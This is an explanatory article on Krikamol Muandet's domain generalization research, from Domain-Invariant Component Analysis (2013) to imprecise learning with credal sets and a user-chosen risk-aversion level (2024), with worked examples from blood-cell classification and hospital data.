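# Krikamol Muandet's work on domain generalization: from invariant features to imprecise learning

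## The problem of predicting on data from a new source

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals or patients, so that it predicts well on data from a new source. Krikamol Muandet, a machine learning researcher, has worked on this problem with different co-authors since 2013, and two of their papers take different approaches. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) proposed Domain-Invariant Component Analysis (DICA), an algorithm that transforms the inputs to make the sources look alike while keeping the information needed to predict the output. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024), by Singh, Chau, Muandet and a fourth co-author, proposed training a single model whose user decides, at the time of use, how far to favour worst-case over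 average performance.

Muandet wrote the 2013 paper at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, as a doctoral student of his co-author Bernhard Schölkopf. He later worked as a lecturer in Thailand and spent four years as a group leader back in Tübingen. In 2022 he moved to the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, where he leads the Rational Intelligence Lab. He received tenure there in 2026 (Theobald, 2026, *Krikamol Muandet Successfully Completes His Tenure Review*).

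### Blood cells from the next patient

The 2013 paper opens with a medical example from Blanchard, Lee and Scott's 2011 paper, *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements to diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from the other cells. An expert does this by hand, drawing a line or polygon on each of a series of two-dimensional scatter plots to exclude unwanted cells. According to the 2011 paper, a modern laboratory handles dozens of cases a day. Laboratories also keep their old cases with the expert's labels, which can serve as training data for software.

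Blood data vary from patient to patient, partly because of biology and partly because of measurement. Among the 35 healthy patients whose blood Blanchard and colleagues used, lymphocytes made up anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent of the cells. In all patients, though, lymphocytes tend to scatter little light sideways and show high levels of a marker called CD45. A classifier is more likely to work on a new patient if it relies on these shared tendencies rather than on quirks of the training patients. Muandet and colleagues wanted a classifier that a laboratory could apply to each new patient without retraining, since time matters in diagnosis.

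### Risk and the assumption behind it

Write X for the input, here the measurements of one cell, and Y for the output, here whether the cell is a lymphocyte. Muandet and colleagues define a domain as a joint distribution P(X, Y), which fixes how often each combination of input and output occurs. Each patient is one domain. In other applications a domain might be a hospital or a US state. A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction, for example 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. The risk of a model f on a domain is its expected loss there:

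R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, a risk of 0.1 means one wrong label in ten.

P(X, Y) is unknown, and the learner (whoever trains the model) has only a sample of n labelled examples. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, replaces the expectation with the average loss over that sample and picks the candidate model with the lowest average. Its justification assumes that all examples, both in training and afterwards, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution.

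Under this assumption, mathematics limits the damage that a finite sample can do. In a lecture, Muandet (2025), in *Imprecise Generalisation*, gave the textbook bound for a finite set H of candidate models and a loss between 0 and B. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the model that ERM picks exceeds the risk of the best candidate by less than

B · √( (2 log(2|H|) + 2 log(1/δ)) / n )

With 1,000 candidates, a loss of at most 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.046 for 10,000 examples and about 0.005 for a million. More data helps, but only for the distribution the data came from. A million cells from one patient allow a precise estimate of the risk on that patient, but not of the risk on the next one.

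The blood-cell data violate the assumption in two ways. The training samples come from several distributions, one per patient, and a new patient's samples come from yet another.

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers six studies, and in all of them models did worse on outside data than on data from their development setting. The largest fall it describes in detail was in a neural network that Harper and colleagues tested on a group of older trauma patients. Its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, dropped from 94 to 70 per cent, while its sensitivity hardly changed. A classifier tested across different hospitals lost little accuracy, going from 92.3 to 91.1 per cent, which the reviewers attributed to good training data from several centres. Six studies are few, and a new hospital usually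 differs from the old one in its patients, scanners and procedures all at once, so the figures show that performance falls but don't isolate the reason.

### Two ways for data to shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each output is given the input. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on, and it can affect either factor or both.

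In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate it with a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The picture is unlike anything in the training set, but the right answer is still "dog". Muandet and colleagues describe the blood-cell problem in much the same way, with a mix of cells that varies from patient to patient and a cell type that is a largely stable function of the cell's chemical attributes.

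If P(Y|X) changes, which is usually called concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on census data from one US state and used in another to predict whether an adult earns at least $50,000. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with a certain age, education and job earn that much in one state and 40 per cent in another (these numbers are invented), because pay also depends on local conditions missing from the census table. The best guess for such a person then changes from yes to no, even though their entries in the table are the same. Zeng and colleagues argue that missing variables make this kind of shift common in tables. In images, changes in P(X) dominate because people label the same picture the same way everywhere.

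A covariate shift can harm a model even though the relation to be learned stays the same. Muandet and colleagues point to misspecification as a cause. If no candidate model captures the relation exactly, the learner gets an approximation that fits where the training inputs lie. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least-squares line for the curve y = x² is y = x − 1/6. The line is never off by more than 1/6 in that range, but at x = 3 it gives about 2.8 and the curve gives 9. Tamang and colleagues describe another cause, spurious features. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, a model can reach a low average loss by detecting grass.

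Concept shift is the harder case, since the training data may contain no information about the new relation between X and Y. The 2013 paper therefore assumes that P(Y|X) is either stable or varies smoothly with P(X). The second assumption allows some concept shift, provided that the inputs of a new domain partly indicate how the relation has changed.

### Adaptation and generalization

Domain adaptation, an older line of research, deals with shift by giving the learner data from the target domain, where the model will be used. Usually few or none of these data have labels. For covariate shift, the learner can reweight the training examples, a method Muandet also explained in the lecture. Call the input distribution P(X) in training and Q(X) in the target domain. The learner multiplies the loss on each training example by Q(X)/P(X) and then minimises the average as before. Suppose two hospitals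 differ only in the age of their patients, and older people make up 20 per cent of the training cases but 60 per cent of those at the target hospital. Each older patient in the training set then gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each younger one a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted average estimates the risk there, as long as P(Y|X) is the same in both places and every kind of patient at the target hospital also appears in the training data. Unlabelled target data are enough to estimate the weights.

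The learner has to repeat the procedure for every new target, which Muandet and colleagues name as the main drawback of adaptation. In domain generalization the learner has no target data during training, so it cannot compute such weights. It does have data from several training domains, and the differences between them give some idea of what tends to vary and what tends to stay the same.

The two problems also have different goals. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, explain that adaptation aims for the lowest possible risk on one fixed target, while generalization aims for low risk averaged over the new domains that might turn up. The lowest achievable average is typically higher than the risk that a model built for any one of those domains could reach. Zeng and colleagues consider it impossible to generalize to a completely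 unknown domain, so they fine-tune their models on 32 labelled examples from the target. They are literally right, because anything could happen in a new domain without some assumption that ties it to the old ones, and work on domain generalization has to supply that assumption.

### A distribution over domains

In 2011, Blanchard, Lee and Scott assumed that data arise in two stages. First a domain is drawn from a probability distribution over domains, called the meta-distribution, and then individual examples are drawn from that domain. The training patients and all future patients are independent draws from the meta-distribution. In effect, the i.i.d. assumption moves from cells to patients. Muandet and colleagues adopted the same set-up in 2013. According to the 2021 paper by Blanchard's group, the 2011 paper was the first to study the problem and Muandet and colleagues coined the name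 "domain generalization", while the idea of a distribution over learning tasks goes back to Jonathan Baxter in 2000.

The number of domains therefore matters separately from the amount of data. The error bound in the 2011 paper has one term that shrinks as the number of cells per patient grows, and others that shrink only with the number of patients N, at the rate 1/√N. Halving those latter terms takes four times as many patients, no matter how many cells are measured in each.

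The predictor of Blanchard and colleagues takes two inputs, the measurements of one cell and the whole unlabelled sample from the same patient. It can therefore adjust to a new patient without further training. This helps to the extent that P(X) carries information about P(Y|X). The expert at the scatter plots relies on the same connection when labelling cells only from how they are distributed. The 2021 paper notes that if P(X) and P(Y|X) vary independently, a domain generalization method will do no better than pooling, which means fitting one ordinary classifier to all the training data combined.

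Pooling was hard to beat on the blood cells too. Blanchard and colleagues trained on 10 patients, with 1,000 cells from each, and tested on the other 25. Their method mislabelled 2.29 per cent of the test cells, and pooling mislabelled 2.32 per cent. A difference of three cells in ten thousand on one small data set is too little to settle whether the method's added complexity is worthwhile.

### Average case and worst case

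Predicting well on new domains can mean more than one thing. Take two models, with these risks on four training domains:

| Model | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

A learner who minimises the average-case risk, (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄)/4, picks model A, while one who minimises the worst-case risk, the largest of the four, picks model B.

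If the four domains are independent draws from a meta-distribution, their average risk estimates the expected risk on the next draw. Singh and colleagues count the 2013 paper among the average-case approaches. The worst case requires no probabilities over domains, which suits a learner who has no idea where the model will be used.

How much the choice matters depends on the new domain. If it will resemble one of the four, with probability p for domain 4 and equal chances for the others, the expected risk of model A is 0.2 + 0.6p. This is below model B's risk of 0.4 when p is less than one third. With all four equally likely, A's expected risk is 0.35, slightly lower than B's. B is the better choice for a hospital that knows it resembles domain 4, whatever the averages are. If the new domain is a mixture of the four, B has a risk of exactly 0.4, while A can have a risk anywhere from 0.1 to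 0.8. Beyond such mixtures, the table gives no guarantee for either model, because the worst of the four observed domains may not be the worst possible.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this choice with an engineer who trains a model on data from hospitals across Europe, for software that doctors may use inside or outside Europe. A cautious doctor would want the model with the better worst-case performance, while a doctor who knows the local conditions well might prefer the one with the better average performance. With the usual methods, the engineer has to commit to one criterion during training, often without knowing which doctor will use the model.

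## Invariant features: Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, 2013

DICA is a preprocessing step that replaces the original measurements with a small number of new features. The learner then trains an ordinary classifier or regression model on these features, written B(X), which should differ little between domains and still predict Y. Muandet and colleagues formalize the second aim by requiring that Y be independent of X given B(X), which means that the original measurements add no information about Y once B(X) is known.

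### Domains as points

To measure how far apart the domains lie, DICA turns each of them into a single point. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, z) that scores the similarity of two inputs. Behind every kernel is a map φ that sends each input to a vector in a feature space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, such that k(x, z) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z). The kernel mean embedding of domain i is the average of these vectors over the domain's inputs:

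μᵢ = E[φ(X)], with X drawn from Pᵢ(X)

With N domains there are N such points. The distributional variance is their average squared distance from their centre μ̄:

V = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − μ̄‖²

V also equals the average similarity of two inputs from the same domain minus the average similarity of two inputs from independently picked domains. Both averages can be calculated with the kernel, so V can be found without computing φ.

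The simplest case is the linear kernel, for which φ(x) = x and the embedding is the ordinary mean. As an invented example, suppose the cells of three patients have mean marker levels of 0, 2 and 4, and a mean size of 1 in every patient. The marker means average 2, and their squared distances from that average are 4, 0 and 4, so their variance is 8/3. The variance of the mean sizes is 0. All the distributional variance therefore lies along the marker, and projecting onto size alone removes it.

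A linear kernel compares only means. If every cell of one patient has size 1, while half of another patient's cells have size 0 and half size 2, the means are equal and V is 0, although the distributions differ. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − z)²/2), the squared distance between the two patients' embeddings is about 0.35. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review that Muandet co-wrote, calls a kernel characteristic if different distributions always have different embeddings. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are characteristic, unlike linear and polynomial kernels. With a characteristic kernel, V is zero only if all domains have the same distribution of inputs.

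### Keeping what the inputs say about the output

Low distributional variance alone does not make a transformation useful. A transformation that sends every input to the same constant has a distributional variance of 0, but a classifier cannot use its output to tell classes apart. Cell size in the example is just as useless if target cells and other cells have the same sizes.

DICA finds the informative directions by inverse regression, which estimates the average of X for each value of Y, the reverse of ordinary regression. With two classes, this gives two class averages, and the features on which they differ are informative about the class. Because DICA takes these averages in the kernel's feature space, it can also detect differences in spread or shape between classes.

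Both aims enter one ratio, which DICA maximises over B:

[ (1/n) · tr(Bᵀ L(L + nεI)⁻¹ K² B) ] / [ tr(Bᵀ KQK B) + tr(Bᵀ K B) ]

Here n is the number of training examples across all domains. K is the n-by-n table of similarities between their inputs, and L is the corresponding table for their outputs. B holds the coefficients of the m new features, tr adds up the contributions of these features, and ε is a small constant that stabilises the inverse. Q contains fixed weights that turn similarities into distributional variance.

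The numerator is large when the new features vary strongly with Y. In the denominator, the term with Q is the distributional variance left after the projection, and the other term is the size of the transformation, a penalty on complexity. Setting the derivative to zero leads to a generalized eigenvalue problem:

(1/n) · L(L + nεI)⁻¹ K² B = (KQK + K) B Γ

Γ is a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues, and the solution consists of the eigenvectors with the m largest. Standard software computes them directly. For a new patient, the laboratory computes the similarity of each cell to all the training cells and multiplies the result by B. The drawback is the size of the tables, since ten training patients with 1,000 cells each already require 100 million entries.

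Despite its name, DICA doesn't guarantee invariant features, because the ratio is a trade-off. For a single direction of length 1, the size term equals 1, so the denominator is 8/3 + 1, or about 3.7, for the marker and 1 for cell size. The marker therefore scores higher only if its numerator is more than about 3.7 times as large. If cell size is unrelated to Y, its numerator is 0 and the marker scores higher however much it varies between domains. The penalty is weaker with a Gaussian kernel. All feature vectors then have length 1, so the variance along such a direction cannot exceed 1, and differences between domains can at most halve a feature's score.

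Several older methods are special cases of DICA or its unsupervised version, UDICA. With data from a single domain, the variance term vanishes and DICA becomes covariance operator inverse regression (COIR). UDICA does not use Y and favors features along which the inputs vary most. With a single domain, UDICA becomes kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA), a standard way to compress data.

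### The bound for new domains

Theorem 5 of the 2013 paper concerns the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its expected loss on new domains from the meta-distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap² ≤ c₁ · (1/N) · tr(Bᵀ KQK B) + tr(Bᵀ K B) · [ c₂ · N(log(1/δ) + 2 log N)/n + (c₃ log(1/δ) + c₄)/N ]

where c₁ to c₄ are constants. The term with Q grows with the distributional variance that remains after the transformation. The rest is the size of the transformation multiplied by two sampling errors, one for the number of examples per domain, n/N, and one for the number of domains, as in the 2011 bound by Blanchard and colleagues. Since both traces also appear in the denominator of DICA's ratio, making that denominator small tightens the bound.

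The gap can be small even when the loss is high on both old and new domains. Preserving the relation to Y should lower the training loss, but Muandet and colleagues had not proved this, writing that "a rigorous demonstration has yet to be found." The theorem also assumes a meta-distribution, and Muandet's 2024 paper drops that assumption.

As printed, the theorem is too strong, because it does not account for the labels. If a transformation sends every input to zero, both traces are 0 and the bound allows no gap in average loss between domains. But if the model predicts "no" for every cell and has a loss of 1 for each target cell, its average loss is the share of target cells, which can be higher in new patients than in the training patients. The proof replaces a difference in average loss between domains with a difference in average prediction, and this step fails when the labels differ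 too. The theorem is better read as a reason to penalise variance than as a guarantee.

### Blood cells and voices

Muandet and colleagues first tried DICA on ten synthetic data sets. The inputs varied between sets, but the output always depended on the same two directions. In plots, the features from DICA and UDICA looked much the same on training data and on unseen sets, while those from kernel PCA and COIR were less stable.

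The medical test used blood samples from transplant patients at risk of graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from the donor attack the patient's tissues. The classifier had to identify immune cells of a type whose frequency correlates with the disease. Muandet and colleagues used samples from 30 patients, with 1,000 to 10,000 cells each, and the target cells made up 10 to 30 per cent of a sample. A classifier that labelled every cell as non-target would be right for 70 to 90 per cent of a patient's cells.

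The researchers trained support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The pooling SVM ignores which patient a cell came from. The distributional SVM, which follows Blanchard and colleagues, also compares the patients' whole samples. In one experiment, they trained on 10 patients and tested on the other 20, with 30 random subsamples of cells. In another, they left out each patient in turn and trained on the remaining 29. The table gives the average accuracies in per cent.

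| Setting | Pooling SVM | Pooling SVM with DICA | Distributional SVM | Distributional SVM with DICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cells per patient | 91.68 | 91.37 | 91.53 | 91.51 |
| 500 cells per patient | 92.11 | 92.71 | 92.81 | 93.42 |
| 1,000 cells per patient | 93.57 | 94.16 | 92.41 | 93.33 |
| One patient left out | 92.03 | 92.72 | 93.19 | 94.80 |

With 100 cells per patient, DICA did not help. With 500 or 1,000, it added between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, about as much as the results varied from one subsample to the next.

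The best result, 94.80 per cent, is 1.6 points higher and removes almost a quarter of the errors. But accuracy varied a lot between patients, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points without DICA and 3.8 with it. With 30 patients, the standard errors are about 1.3 and 0.7 points, so on these averages alone the gain could be chance. A test on the differences for each patient would be more sensitive. The smaller spread may matter more to a laboratory than the average, since it suggests fewer patients with very poor results. UDICA with the distributional SVM reached only 92.74 per cent, less than the SVM on the raw measurements, so lowering the variance without regard to Y didn't improve accuracy there.

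The other data set has voice recordings from 42 people with early-stage Parkinson's disease, about 200 per person. The task was to use 16 voice measures to predict a clinician's two scores for symptom severity, one for motor symptoms and one in total. Muandet and colleagues trained Gaussian process regression, a kernel method for predicting numbers, on 30 people and tested it on the rest. In the distributional version, DICA lowered the typical error (the root mean square error) from 11.50 to 10.02 points on the total score and from 8.57 to 8.35 on the motor score. They describe DICA's advantage on these data as consistent but not statistically significant. In the pooling version, DICA lowered the error on the total score from 12.67 to 11.05, but most of that improvement came from compressing the data, since kernel PCA, which does not use domain information, lowered it to 11.20.

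### When label shares differ

The blood data also show that DICA's two aims can conflict. If B(X) has the same distribution and the same relation to Y in two domains, the share of target cells must also be the same in both. So when the shares differ, features that keep the same relation to Y must differ in distribution.

Simple arithmetic shows what it would cost to ignore this. Let q be the share of cells that a classifier labels as targets. In a domain with 10 per cent target cells, its error rate is at least |q − 0.1|. For example, if it marks 25 per cent of the cells as targets, at least 15 per cent of all cells have the wrong label. In a domain with 30 per cent target cells, the error rate is at least |q − 0.3|. If the predictions have the same distribution in both domains, q is the same number in both, and

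|q − 0.1| + |q − 0.3| ≥ 0.2

for every possible q. The two error rates sum to at least 20 percentage points, and one of them is at least 10. If the two domains have different values of q, the minimum falls by exactly that difference. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved this inequality for a problem in fairness, where the domains are groups of people and the model has to give positive decisions to both groups at the same rate.

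DICA can avoid the problem because it penalises distributional variance without requiring it to be zero. A feature that equals 1 for target cells and 0 for all others has means of 0.1 and 0.3 in the two domains and a distributional variance of 0.01. By the same calculation as for the marker, this raises the denominator from 1 to 1.01, a negligible increase for a perfect predictor. The objection applies most strongly to methods that push for identical distributions, and it shows that a lower distributional variance is not always an improvement.

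The best-known formal result is by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. They proved that the error rates on two domains sum to at least

½ · (d(labels) − d(features))²

whenever the bracket is not negative. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two domains, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For label shares of 10 and 30 per cent and perfectly matched features, the formula gives only 2.3 percentage points, against 20 from the direct argument. The authors say themselves that their bound is not the tightest.

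They also constructed an example in which matching fails even though the label shares are equal. In the first domain, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. In the second, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is right in both domains. Adding 1 to the inputs in the first domain and subtracting 1 in the second moves both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1. The input distributions then match perfectly, but the labels are reversed, so any classifier that is right in one domain is wrong in the other. DICA would reject this transformation if both were training domains, because the pooled class averages coincide and the numerator is 0. This protection does not extend to a new domain, where DICA has no labels.

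Zhao and colleagues then trained a neural network to match features between collections of handwritten and photographed digits. Accuracy on the target collection peaked within ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source kept rising. This fits the theory, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of differing label shares from other ways matching can go wrong.

Recent papers still raise this objection. Cao, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains*, describe two hospitals, one with many cases of pneumonia and the other with many enlarged hearts. A method that aligns the two sets of images may match one disease with the other. Their own method deliberately avoids aligning P(X). *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) adds that forcing features to be invariant can discard information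 about the label and so raise the loss on the training domains, and that a looser constraint may lower the bound on the loss in new domains.

### Matching within each class

Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) proposed a fix in *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*. They question the assumption that P(Y|X) is stable across domains. They argue that this is plausible if X causes Y, but that often Y causes X, as when a person's identity determines how their face looks in a photograph. In that case, P(X) and P(Y|X) tend to change together.

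Their method therefore computes the distributional variance separately for each class, for instance between the target cells of different patients, and adds up the results. Since a class may have few examples, a further penalty compares whole domains after reweighting them so that every class has the same share. The perfect feature from above now has no distributional variance, because it equals 1 for target cells and 0 for other cells in every domain. As in DICA, the solution comes from a generalized eigenvalue problem.

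Li and colleagues tested their method on 20 tasks with photographs, training on some image collections and testing on others. It had the highest or joint highest accuracy in 18 tasks. DICA did worse than kernel PCA in 19. The most informative comparison is with scatter component analysis, a 2017 method that also separates the classes but matches whole domains. Li's method was more accurate than it in 19 of the 20 tasks, which supports matching within classes, although Li and colleagues ran all the comparisons themselves.

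The repair, matching within classes, makes the joint distribution of features and labels the same in every domain only if the new domain has the same label shares as the pooled training data. Li and colleagues admit this, but expect a mismatch to do little harm if the features predict the label well.

An example from Cao and colleagues shows how much a change in class proportions can harm a classifier, even when the features within each class keep the same distribution. Two classes have bell-shaped distributions with standard deviation 1, centred at −1 and 1 on the only feature that matters, in both the training domain and the new one. The class centred at −1 makes up 10 per cent of the training domain and 90 per cent of the new one. The best classifier for the training domain puts its threshold at about −1.1 and has an error rate of 7 per cent there. In the new domain, its error rate is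 49 per cent.

A bound by Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, helps explain the jump. It splits the extra risk in a new domain into a part due to changed features within the classes and a part due to changed label shares. The second part multiplies the change in each class's share by the model's training risk on that class and sums over the classes, so it is small when the model has low error on every class. In the example, the classifier mislabels 54 per cent of the rare class, which adds little to the overall error in training but dominates it once that class is common.

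Features within a class can also differ between domains for legitimate reasons. If one hospital sees more severe cases of a disease than another, a reliable sign of the disease will look different among its patients, and matching features within classes would penalise that sign. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) makes this objection more generally.

If only the label shares change, anyone who knows the new shares can correct for the change by moving the threshold, without retraining. In the example, moving it from −1.1 to 1.1 brings the error rate in the new domain back to 7 per cent. The learner cannot make this correction in advance, but a hospital can make it if it knows roughly how common the disease is among its patients.

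## Imprecise learning: leaving the choice of caution to the user, 2024

The theory behind DICA assumed a meta-distribution and aimed for low average risk. Muandet questioned both choices in a 2024 paper on imprecise learning that he wrote with Anurag Singh, Siu Lun Chau and Shahine Bouabid.

### Who should choose

Singh and colleagues distinguish the learner, an engineer in their hospital example, from the operator, a doctor who uses the model and knows the setting. If training data and later data come from the same distribution, the distinction hardly matters, because a low loss in training is also what the doctor wants. If the domains differ, someone has to decide what counts as good performance on an unknown domain. Singh and colleagues consider this a value judgement that belongs to the operator, and more data from the same hospitals would not settle it.

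In the 2025 lecture, Muandet described the conventional learner as first choosing which distribution to prepare for and then using statistics to find the best model for it. Imprecise learning leaves the choice of distribution to the operator.

Consulting the doctor can be slow, costly or impossible, because the doctor and the engineer often work for different institutions. A model built to one doctor's wishes may also suit the next doctor badly, and the first may change their mind. The engineer could instead give each hospital the training data to train its own model. A blog post about the method, *Imprecise Learning* (2024), compares this to giving a friend cash instead of a birthday present, since the friend gets the right thing but has to do the work. Sharing the data can also compromise privacy.

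The choice depends on local knowledge as well as values. Two equally cautious doctors can want different models because one of them knows that the local patients resemble a difficult training domain. This strengthens the case for asking the operator, who has both the knowledge and the values, but it also means that the operator's answer has to express both.

### An objection to meta-distributions

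Singh and colleagues argue that using a meta-distribution to represent uncertainty about the future domain brings back the i.i.d. assumption, and they name the 2013 paper as one example. They take the argument from the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*.

Suppose that domain i turns up with probability wᵢ. The expected risk of a model f on the next domain is then

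Σᵢ wᵢ · E[ℓ(f(X), Y) under Pᵢ] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) under P̄], where P̄ = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ

The right-hand side is the ordinary risk on a single distribution, the mixture P̄. Model A from the earlier table has risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so its expected risk is 0.35 whether the next hospital is one of four equally likely types or an equal blend of all four. Anyone who chooses models by expected risk therefore behaves as if P̄ were the only possible distribution.

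A defender of meta-distributions can accept this equation and still deny that the two learning problems are the same. Cells from one patient share that patient's distribution, so they are not independent draws from P̄. Blanchard and colleagues similarly note that their method's expected risk has the form of an ordinary supervised learning risk, but its training examples are neither independent nor identically distributed.

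Their predictor also uses the new patient's unlabelled cells to infer the kind of domain, which a single fixed rule for P̄ cannot do. This part of the defence depends on having a sample of inputs from the new domain, and *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places methods with this requirement between adaptation and generalization proper. A blood sample provides those inputs, but a model that has to judge the first patient at a new hospital has no earlier patients' data from there to use.

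The equation also covers only the average. Suppose a hospital uses model A on 1,000 patients and can cope with at most 500 errors. If the patients were independent draws from P̄, the number of errors would be close to 350 and almost never above 500. If the hospital is instead equally likely to be any one of the four domains, it should expect about 100, 200, 300 or 800 errors, depending on the domain, and the probability of more than 500 is one quarter. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, so it does not reveal this danger. Myers (1993), in *The Need for Second-order Probability Distributions Under Repeated Trials*, argued more generally that a single averaged probability is not enough for repeated decisions with nonlinear utilities or catastrophic outcomes.

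Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) built a method on a goal of this kind in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. They choose a probability α and look for the model with the lowest α-quantile, the level that its risk stays at or below with probability α over domains. Model A's quantile is 0.3 for α = 0.75 and 0.8 for α = 0.9. Model B's risk is 0.4 in every domain, so its quantile is 0.4 for any α. These quantiles depend on the spread of risks over domains, which P̄ does not determine.

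So "equivalent to the i.i.d. assumption" is too strong, except for the expected risk of a fixed model. A more lasting worry is where the meta-distribution comes from. A laboratory's past patients may well be a fair sample of its future ones, but European hospitals that happened to share their data are not a random sample of hospitals worldwide, and the engineer has no evidence for any particular probabilities. Walley argued that no single probability distribution can properly represent such ignorance. For example, a probability of one half would have to describe both a coin tested thoroughly and found fair and a coin that nobody has examined.

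### Credal sets and partial rankings

Singh and colleagues replace the meta-distribution with a credal set, a set of distributions that the learner treats as possible without assigning probabilities to them. Under the i.i.d. assumption, this set contains only one distribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares a credal set to a committee in which each member holds one precise opinion.

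With d training domains, a natural credal set contains all their mixtures:

K = { w₁P₁ + … + w_dP_d : every wᵢ ≥ 0 and the wᵢ add up to 1 }

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) explains this shape by noting that if fixed but unknown probabilities determine which source the data come from, the possible distributions are exactly these mixtures. According to *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025), work on generalization to new domains commonly assumes that the new distribution lies in this set. This is still a substantial assumption, since a hospital with an unfamiliar scanner may not resemble any mixture of the old hospitals.

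Under a credal set K, model f counts as at least as good as model g only when its expected loss is no higher under every distribution in K. The risk on a mixture of training domains is the weighted average of the risks on those domains, so comparing the two models on each domain is enough. Model B ranks above a model with a risk of 0.5 on every domain. Models A and B are unranked relative to each other because A has a lower risk on the first three domains and a higher risk on the fourth.

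Being unranked differs from being equally good. If two options were equally good, a small improvement to one would make it the better option. If A's risk fell by 0.01 on every domain, its risk on domain 4 would still be 0.79, well above B's 0.4, and the committee would still disagree. The data alone therefore cannot identify a best model, and someone has to add a judgement. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026), which deals with uncertain labels, postpones that judgement in a similar way by keeping the full range of expected losses instead of training only for the worst one.

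### One number for caution

Singh and colleagues let the operator express a judgement through a single number, the risk-aversion level λ, which runs from 0 to 1. It enters through the Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the risk over the worst share, 1 − λ, of the domains. They decided against having the operator give a weight to each training domain because the weights are hard to interpret and an operator might favour the domains on which prediction is easy.

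That share may include only part of a domain, so the exact definition needs some care. Let F(r) be the share of domains with a risk of at most r, and let r_λ be the smallest of the observed risks for which F(r_λ) ≥ λ. The standard formula, as given by Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, is

CVaR_λ = c · r_λ + (1 − c) · (average of all risks Rᵢ > r_λ), with c = (F(r_λ) − λ)/(1 − λ)

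If no risk exceeds r_λ, CVaR is r_λ. For model A and λ = 0.5, r_λ is 0.2 and c is 0, so CVaR is the average of 0.3 and 0.8. For λ = 0.6, the worst 40 per cent of the domains consist of all of domain 4 and three fifths of domain 3. Then r_λ is 0.3, c is 0.375, and CVaR is 0.375 · 0.3 + 0.625 · 0.8, or about 0.61.

| λ | Domains that count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 0.35 | 0.40 |
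| 0.5 | worst half | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | worst 40 per cent | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 to 1 | worst one | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The preferred model changes from A to B at λ = 1/6, where both score 0.40, so even a mildly cautious operator would choose B.

Singh and colleagues print the formula with "≥" instead of ">" in the tail average. This must be a mistake, because at λ = 0 their version gives model A a score of about 0.29 instead of its average, 0.35. Muandet's lecture slides use ">".

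In terms of the credal set, CVaR is the highest risk over all mixtures in which no domain has a weight above 1/(d(1 − λ)). With four domains and λ = 0.5, that limit is one half, and the worst mixture for model A is half domain 3 and half domain 4. Raising λ widens the set of mixtures that the operator wants protection against. At λ = 0 only the equal mixture remains, so even the average risk depends on which domains the learner happened to collect.

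### A model with two inputs

An ordinary model computes a prediction from the input x alone. Singh and colleagues train an augmented model h(x, λ), which also takes the risk-aversion level λ. The doctor sets λ when using the software, without retraining the model.

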